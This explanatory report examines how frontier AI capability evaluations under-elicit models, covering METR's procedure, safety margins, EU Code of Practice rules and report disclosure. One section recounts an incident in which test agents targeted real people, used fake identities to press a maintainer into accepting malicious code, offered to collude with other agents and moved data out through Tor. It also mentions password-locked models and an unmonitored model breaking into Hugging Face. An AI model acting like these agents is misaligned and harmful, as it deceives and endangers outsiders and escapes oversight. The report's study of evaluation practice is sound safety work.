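Anthropic's 2023 policy warned that testing commercial models could produce false negatives, for instance because of refusals, but the company has not said that default settings were why its tests left out these techniques. Defaults have also changed since then. Reasoning models write out their reasoning by default, so relying on defaults now weakens tests more through low effort settings, short token limits and single attempts than through missing chain-of-thought.

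### Low expectations and the incentive to score low

A team that believes a model is far below a threshold has little reason to spend weeks on elicitation. The 2023 policy explicitly allowed testers to start with something simple, such as a multiple-choice test, and move on to more thorough tests only if the model did well. The 2024 version required no further testing for a model that wasn't "notably more capable" than the last fully tested one.

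It makes sense to start with a test that takes little effort, and a weak one can be good enough if the margin is large. But elicitation matters at this first stage too. If a multiple-choice test doesn't let the model reason, its score may stay too low to trigger the better test that would have revealed the ability. Evaluators then go on believing the model is weak because nobody tests it properly.

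It is well documented that, after the review, Anthropic defended its results by arguing that its models were far from the thresholds. The same belief may plausibly have led testers to leave out the techniques in the first place, but this is an inference. By February 2026, the company could no longer make this argument about biology, because its models were passing the easy tests.

Developers may also benefit from a low score. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic could have to pause training if a model reached a threshold before suitable safeguards were ready. If the company discovered that a model already on sale was under-elicited and could pass the tests, it had to stop supplying new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Retesting a released model with better methods could therefore cost the company a lot of money.

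Anthropic has acknowledged such pressures in general. In May 2024, it said that specifying test results in advance helps prevent production pressures from weakening its standards. Williams and Freund report that one of Anthropic's reasons for the 2026 rewrite was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold. This is good evidence that the incentive existed, but not that it influenced anyone's choice of prompts in 2024.

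Some of the evidence suggests otherwise. Anthropic disclosed the omission itself, and in May 2025 it activated stronger safeguards for biological and chemical risks without having established that its models were over the threshold. The incentive can also affect results without anyone being dishonest. A tester who gets a surprisingly high score will probably check for leaked answers and faulty scoring, but if everyone hoped for and expected a low score, nobody may check whether the test was able to show what the model can do.

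Most developers have the opposite incentive on tests of commercially useful skills. They want to advertise their best scores in programming or mathematics, so they have a reason to use every method that helps. The same company could therefore elicit a model's programming ability much better than its hacking ability, although the two overlap. One way to check for this is to compare the methods used in the two sets of tests.

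### When testing itself is dangerous

By 2026, testers had another reason to hold back, because a capable agent with realistic tools could harm people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a hacking exercise that the British institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI counted 19 actions, spread across 10 of the runs, in which agents went beyond their task on the live internet and targeted real people and organisations.

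Two of AISI's decisions about elicitation made this possible. It had given the agents open internet access, because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. It had also run them without the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous behaviour. Both decisions were common practice in tests of maximum capability.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise. Later agents found and used accounts and files that earlier ones had left behind.

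AISI discovered the incident on 28 July, when its security staff saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They contained it within about an hour. The investigation found no evidence of harm, but AISI acknowledged that several cases had come close. The agents had permission to use the internet, so they hadn't broken out of a sealed environment. Nobody had told them not to deceive people or attack outside systems. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had also led the agent to conclude that the exercise was impossible to solve within its intended limits.

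Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs. If each run had an independent 21% chance of such behaviour, ten runs would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one case. This is only a rough illustration, because the runs weren't independent: agents reused each other's work. But best-of-N sampling gives an agent more chances to do damage as well as to succeed, and larger token budgets give it more time. The shared accounts also undermine pass@k, which assumes each attempt starts from scratch.

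AISI stopped the related evaluations immediately and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. About two months later, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most of its evaluation work could resume. AISI had tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designed the tests and their environments.

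In this documented case, safety concerns stopped tests altogether, whereas in the 2024 case developers still ran tests but with weaker methods. Similar concerns could easily lead testers to weaken their elicitation. The simplest way to prevent such an incident is to cut off internet access, but a model that can't download a tool or look up a known flaw may fail a task that a real attacker could complete with the model's help. AISI's answer is to control access more precisely and require testers to justify it each time. Testers can keep much of the realism by letting a model download approved software but not message strangers. They will still learn less about attacks that depend on deceiving people, unless they simulate people for the model to deceive.

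## How much elicitation is enough and what a report should disclose

Testers can always try another prompt or tool, so they need a rule for when to stop. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, they have done enough when they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and don't think another team could significantly beat their score. They don't have to prove that no better method exists. METR points out that no tester could rule out that, if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them would produce a large gain within a week.

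### METR's procedure

The procedure needs two sets of tasks: a development set, which the testers use for tuning, and a test set, which they keep back for the final score. METR designed it mainly for tests of autonomous abilities but meant it to work for other abilities too. It has seven steps:

1. The testers fine-tune the model at least to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent, and they give it the best scaffold available. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the one that scores highest.
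2. They run the model on the development set, find the most important causes of failure and sort them into three types: spurious failures, real limitations and trade-offs.
3. They fix all the spurious failures and work on the others, then run the model again. They can stop once they have addressed every major type of failure, or once they have addressed the top five causes and new types keep emerging.
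4. They run the model on the test set, where they may correct spurious failures but not real limitations.
5. They check the results for warning signs.
6. They apply the whole procedure to a familiar model, such as GPT-4, and check that its score is plausible.
7. They write a report and sign a declaration.

How testers treat a failed run depends on its type:

| Type | Example | On the development set | On the test set |
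|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious failure | A bug cuts off the task instructions before the model reads them | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, continue from that point, or count the run as a success |
| Real limitation | The model struggles to use information from earlier in a long task | Try to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The browsing tool misreads some websites, and each site needs its own fix | Fix it in a general way, or decide to excuse it | Leave it as a failure, unless the testers decided to excuse it |

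Bugs always count as spurious failures, but a model's bad habits are harder to classify. METR treats a habit as spurious if an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct it, and if the errors mostly go in the same direction. For example, the failure is spurious if the model keeps giving up on the practice server because it assumes that such a hard task must contain a mistake. If it sometimes gives up too early and at other times spends hours on a hopeless approach, no single instruction will help, and the failure is a trade-off or a real limitation.

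The top-five rule limits the tuning, but it can leave many failures unaddressed. Suppose that 70 of 100 development runs fail for reasons that aren't spurious, and that the five biggest causes account for 45 of them. The testers may then move on without trying to fix the other 25. They also decide what counts as one cause. If they list forgotten passwords, forgotten file locations and forgotten dead ends separately, they use up three of the five causes on problems that one better memory tool might have solved.

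An outside reviewer can check some of this by reading the transcripts. Every test run counted as a failure needs a summary of what went wrong. The failure must also be a real limitation or trade-off that first appeared on the test set, persisted despite the testers' attempts to fix it, or remained after they had dealt with the five biggest causes of failure. The reviewer can confirm that the testers followed this procedure, but not that they found the most the model can do.

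METR's warning signs can reveal some of the remaining problems. Success rates should be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest, so a low rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. Widely varying scores on repeated runs of one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten, suggest that the instructions are ambiguous, the software sometimes crashes or a lucky guess earns most of the points. Testers may exclude or repeat runs at their discretion, but not to lower the total score. METR treats a significant drop in the score after such changes as evidence of gaming.

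METR also suggests, but doesn't require, running the procedure on a password-locked model of the kind Greenblatt and colleagues built. If the lock changes the final score, the testers' elicitation would miss an ability that a model was hiding.

In the closing declaration, the testers state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that their safety margin is sufficient. METR would like both statements checked later, by having another team try to beat the score and by comparing the forecast with what the model turns out to be able to do. Google's rerun showed that Meta's exploit tests would have failed such a check.

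METR published the procedure without fully testing it, and planned to add the score testers should expect from the reference model only after a complete trial. The procedure's main strength is that testers have to write down why each run failed, which would be useful even if the three types turned out not to be natural groups.

### When weaker elicitation is defensible

Thorough elicitation takes time that a developer could spend on other tests. METR designed its evaluation protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. Testers can reasonably do less if the score is too far below the threshold for better methods to raise it that high, or if the developer already applies the safeguards that a high score would trigger.

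#### A large margin

Whether a margin is large enough depends on how much better elicitation might add. Percentage points are a poor way to carry a gain from one test to another, because a model that scores 50% can't gain 62 points. The odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, don't have this problem. If better elicitation multiplies the odds by $g$, a model with a basic score of $s$ stays below a threshold of $t$ only if

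$$g\,\frac{s}{1-s} < \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The published gaps give very different values of $g$. METR's better scaffold raised an agent's score from 30% to 38%, which multiplies the odds by 1.4. Palisade's improvements raised GPT-4o's from 31% to 93%, partly through extra attempts, which multiplies them by about 30. With the invented developer's threshold of 20%, the basic test would have to meet these requirements:

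| Assumed gain from better elicitation | Basic success rate must be below | Failures in a row needed to show this with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 14 |
| As in METR's study | 14.9% | 19 |
| As in Palisade's study | 0.8% | About 360 |
| As in Google's rerun of Meta's test (5% to 100%) | No score is low enough | No number is enough |

A model that scores 10% in a basic test may have less margin below the threshold than its developer thinks. A gain like METR's would raise the score to 14%, still below the threshold, but a gain like Palisade's would raise it to 77%.

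Weak elicitation can also be expensive. At $300 per run, 14 failures on a single task cost $4,200 and 360 cost $108,000. The developer could often spend the difference better on improving the scaffold.

These figures assume that a gain in one test carries over to another, which nobody has shown. A developer could get better evidence by eliciting thoroughly on a sample of its own tasks, measuring the gain there and adding a margin for the rest. OpenAI's framework similarly uses automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, and occasional deeper studies to check that those tests are valid.

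METR's protocol includes such an adjustment: before comparing a model's time horizon with a threshold, the evaluator raises the horizon to allow for further training or months of additional elicitation. In the earlier example, a model had a horizon of 1.7 hours. If better elicitation closed its shortfall of 6 percentage points on the second-easiest level and added 8 points on each of the next three, these small gains would lengthen the horizon by about half, to 2.6 hours.

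METR also proposed a very conservative limit of one hour. If the protocol gives a horizon below that, METR thought the risk of catastrophic harm was unlikely to exceed 0.1%, even if the developer later scaled the model up fourfold. But the limit assumes that the evaluator has done the elicitation. A developer that skipped it and measured 45 minutes couldn't rely on the limit, because the same gain from elicitation would take the model to 68 minutes.

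#### Safeguards already in place

If a developer has already decided to treat a model as over a threshold, a better test can't change that decision. OpenAI began monitoring all of Astra's agentic uses, including training and evaluation, while it was still working out whether the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Waiting for a precise score would only have delayed the monitoring.

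The developer still needs to know roughly how capable the model is, because the safeguards may not be strong enough. Suppose they stop 95% of the gang's attempts, and the gang makes 50. If the model succeeds in 14% of the attempts that get through, the gang has a 30% chance of at least one break-in. If better elicitation would have shown a 55% success rate, that chance is 75%. There may also be a higher threshold to test for. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, but one at the Critical level needs them during development too, so a developer that treats its model as High still has to test for Critical.

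During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Underestimating a model's capabilities is most dangerous when the developer also uses that estimate to decide which safeguards to leave off.

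### When a score is too high

Testers who work hard to raise a score can also overstate a model's ability. A developer may then needlessly delay a harmless model or restrict useful work. This does less harm if the developer first responds to a high score with further testing. METR recommends that when a model crosses an early threshold, the developer should often pause and build better evaluations before taking expensive precautions. It also warns that developers under pressure could design the new tests to give the results they want.

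**Memorised answers** can push a model's score over a threshold. Suppose a model solves three of ten tasks, for a score of 30%, but remembered the solutions to two of them. Without those two tasks, it has solved one of eight, or 12.5%. METR tells testers to look for specific evidence before they exclude a task, such as long verbatim quotations from a known solution, or a high score despite reasoning that shows little understanding. If a task normally takes repeated debugging and the model writes a working program on its first try, it has probably seen the solution before. A surprisingly high score isn't enough evidence by itself, because a developer that wanted a low result could then exclude every surprising success.

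The EU's Code of Practice for AI models, discussed below, recommends preventing the problem, for example by separating training data from test data and respecting canary strings. These are unusual pieces of text that test designers put in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data.

Lucky guesses tend to show up as occasional successes on very hard tasks by a model that fails easier ones. Testers can rerun such a task and, if the successes don't recur, change the scoring so that guesses get no credit.

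**Tuning prompts on the test set** inflates the score. If testers instead tune too closely to the development set, the score may be too low, because tricks that suit those tasks can lower performance on others. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set is a sign of this. METR suggests that testers then try a less tuned version to see whether it does better on the test set.

Wrongly excused failures raise the score more under some of METR's options than others. Suppose the model's true success rate is 14%, and the testers misjudge one in ten of its failures as spurious. If they count those runs as successes, the score rises to about 23%, which is above the 20% threshold. If they rerun them, it rises only to about 15%. Rerunning is therefore much safer when testers aren't sure why a run failed. But rerunning every failure gives the model a second attempt at each task it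 failed, which raises the score to about 26%.

METR's guidelines make it harder to throw out a success than to excuse a failure. They recommend changing and rerunning a task because of a suspicious success only if the software has a clear bug or people now find the task significantly easier than before. This asymmetry makes sense for a developer that would prefer a low score, but the opposite rule might be better for a research group that gets attention by reporting alarming results.

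### What the rules require

The European Union has made elicitation a matter of legal compliance. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

A voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts and published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the part on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Developers that haven't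 signed must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict access to the European market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026). Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions.

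The requirements for elicitation are in the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, reproduces online. Signatories commit to:

- use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model;
- match the elicitation that the relevant attackers could carry out, as well as the tools and scaffolds that ordinary users will probably have;
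- keep a safety margin that takes possible under-elicitation into account;
- give their testers enough computing for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower scores.

The glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so a developer can't defend a weak test by showing that its competitors do the same. The Code doesn't name chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-N sampling, but its examples include prompt engineering and adjusting the compute a model uses during a test. If the relevant attackers would make repeated attempts, a signatory whose tests left out repeated attempts would fall short of the Code's standard. This applies to Anthropic too, even though its own policy no longer sets a standard for elicitation.

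The Code also describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, which is more time than testers often get. METR, for example, had ten for its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1.

Signatories may use a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out a systemic risk, a strict version of the large-margin argument. They can also skip parts of the assessment for a model that is no more capable than one they have already found safe, as measured by up-to-date but lightweight benchmarks. But two models with equal scores on a quick test may respond differently to better elicitation. AISI found that newer models gained more from large token budgets than older ones, so a new model that matches an old one in a short test could beat it by a wide margin in a long one.

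A signatory has to test thoroughly even if it has stronger safeguards. In its report to the AI Office, it has to compare the risk from the fully elicited model to the risk with safeguards in place.

#### Company policies and government guidance

OpenAI's framework sets a similar standard to the Code's, but OpenAI can change its own policy. It announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026, though two weeks later it still used the existing thresholds to classify Astra. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set the looser aim of equipping models with suitable scaffolds and other additions during testing, but Google also has to meet the Code's standard because it is a signatory.

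Guidance from the British and American institutes is less binding. AISI has no regulation to enforce, so its protocol for elicitation experiments is advice, as is the testing guidance from the international network of government institutes, which includes the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Such guidance can still gain some legal force indirectly, because a signatory of the Code will find it hard to argue that its tests were state of the art if they left out a method that government institutes and leading researchers routinely use.

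#### What the rules leave open

Nobody has set a standard for how many attempts, how many tokens or how much fine-tuning is enough. Fixed numbers would soon go out of date, but without them developers have a lot of discretion. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI policy institute GovAI, concludes that biological evaluations are hard to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and report formats.

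Martino Lena (2026) criticises the rules in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. Developers decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and she argues that nothing compels them to disclose that they made these decisions. She proposes a public classification that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

Signatories do have to give the AI Office a detailed justification for accepting a model's risks, including the safety margin and the conditions under which the justification would fail. An honest justification would probably cover some of these decisions. But a developer could report every method and score without mentioning that it ran out of time.

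### What a report should disclose

Readers of an evaluation need enough information to judge whether an attacker could do better than the testers did. Nine items cover most of it. The entries in the middle column are for the invented server test:

| Item | Example entry | What readers can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Final model, trained not to refuse | Whether refusals lowered the score |
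| Prompts | Full text, chosen from six on practice tasks | Whether the instructions were clear, and whether luck chose the prompt |
| Reasoning setting | High and maximum, reported separately | Whether the model had a chance to reason |
| Attempts | 50 runs, with the result of each | The chance of success in ten attempts |
| Selection rule | A program checks the hidden string; one success is enough | Whether an attacker could pick out the same success |
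| Tools | Command line and common hacking tools, no internet | What an attacker could add |
| Token budget | 50 million per run; 4% of runs reached the limit | Whether longer runs might succeed |
| Training | Following instructions and using tools, but not hacking | Whether the testers uncovered a skill or taught it |
| Methods not tried | Several agents working together; training on hacking tasks | Where the score is most likely to be too low |

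Some of these take only a few words, yet authors often leave them out, as the *Frontier Lag* audit found with reasoning settings.

A list of methods not tried is the item a developer has most reason to leave out of a report, and it would have mattered most in Anthropic's 2024 case. A useful entry would name the method, the tests affected and the reason for not using it, and estimate how much it might have added to the score. It would be enough to write, "We made one attempt per task because experts had to grade each answer; three attempts on a sample of tasks raised the score by 4 points."

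The Code covers much of this list. A signatory's report must describe how testers elicited the model, how they scored it, how results differed between versions and settings, and what access and resources the testers had. It must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random samples let readers check whether the model ran out of tokens or misunderstood the task, but five would often miss a rare problem. If 4% of runs reached the token limit, a sample of five would contain none of them 82% of the time.

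The Code doesn't explicitly ask for methods that testers left out.

The AI Office gets the full report, while the public gets at most a summary. Some secrecy is justified, since the best prompts for a biological weapons test could help somebody build a weapon, and a published test can end up in the next model's training data. But developers can publish the number of attempts, the token budget and the reasoning setting without helping an attacker much. If they have to withhold a prompt, they can say what kind it was and let an independent tester confirm the description.

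Reports already contain some of these items. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported with the Code's requirements. It notes that Anthropic reported flexible token limits for its cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and pass@5 results for some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Pass@5 means the model had five attempts. For long written answers, readers also need to know who identified the correct one, because a novice might not have been able to.

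How much a report should disclose also depends on its conclusion. In its September 2026 account of Astra's cyber abilities, for example, OpenAI identified the version it tested and explained how it dealt with possible memorisation. Because OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, readers mainly need to know that the successes were real. The exact token budget and the methods not tried matter relatively little for that conclusion, since more tokens or better methods could only have revealed more ability.

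If OpenAI had used the same tests to argue that Astra was below the threshold, it would have needed all nine items. The account's results on safeguards need the same detail, because readers learn little from the number of jailbreaks a model refused unless they know how skilled the attackers were, how many attempts they made and what they didn't try.
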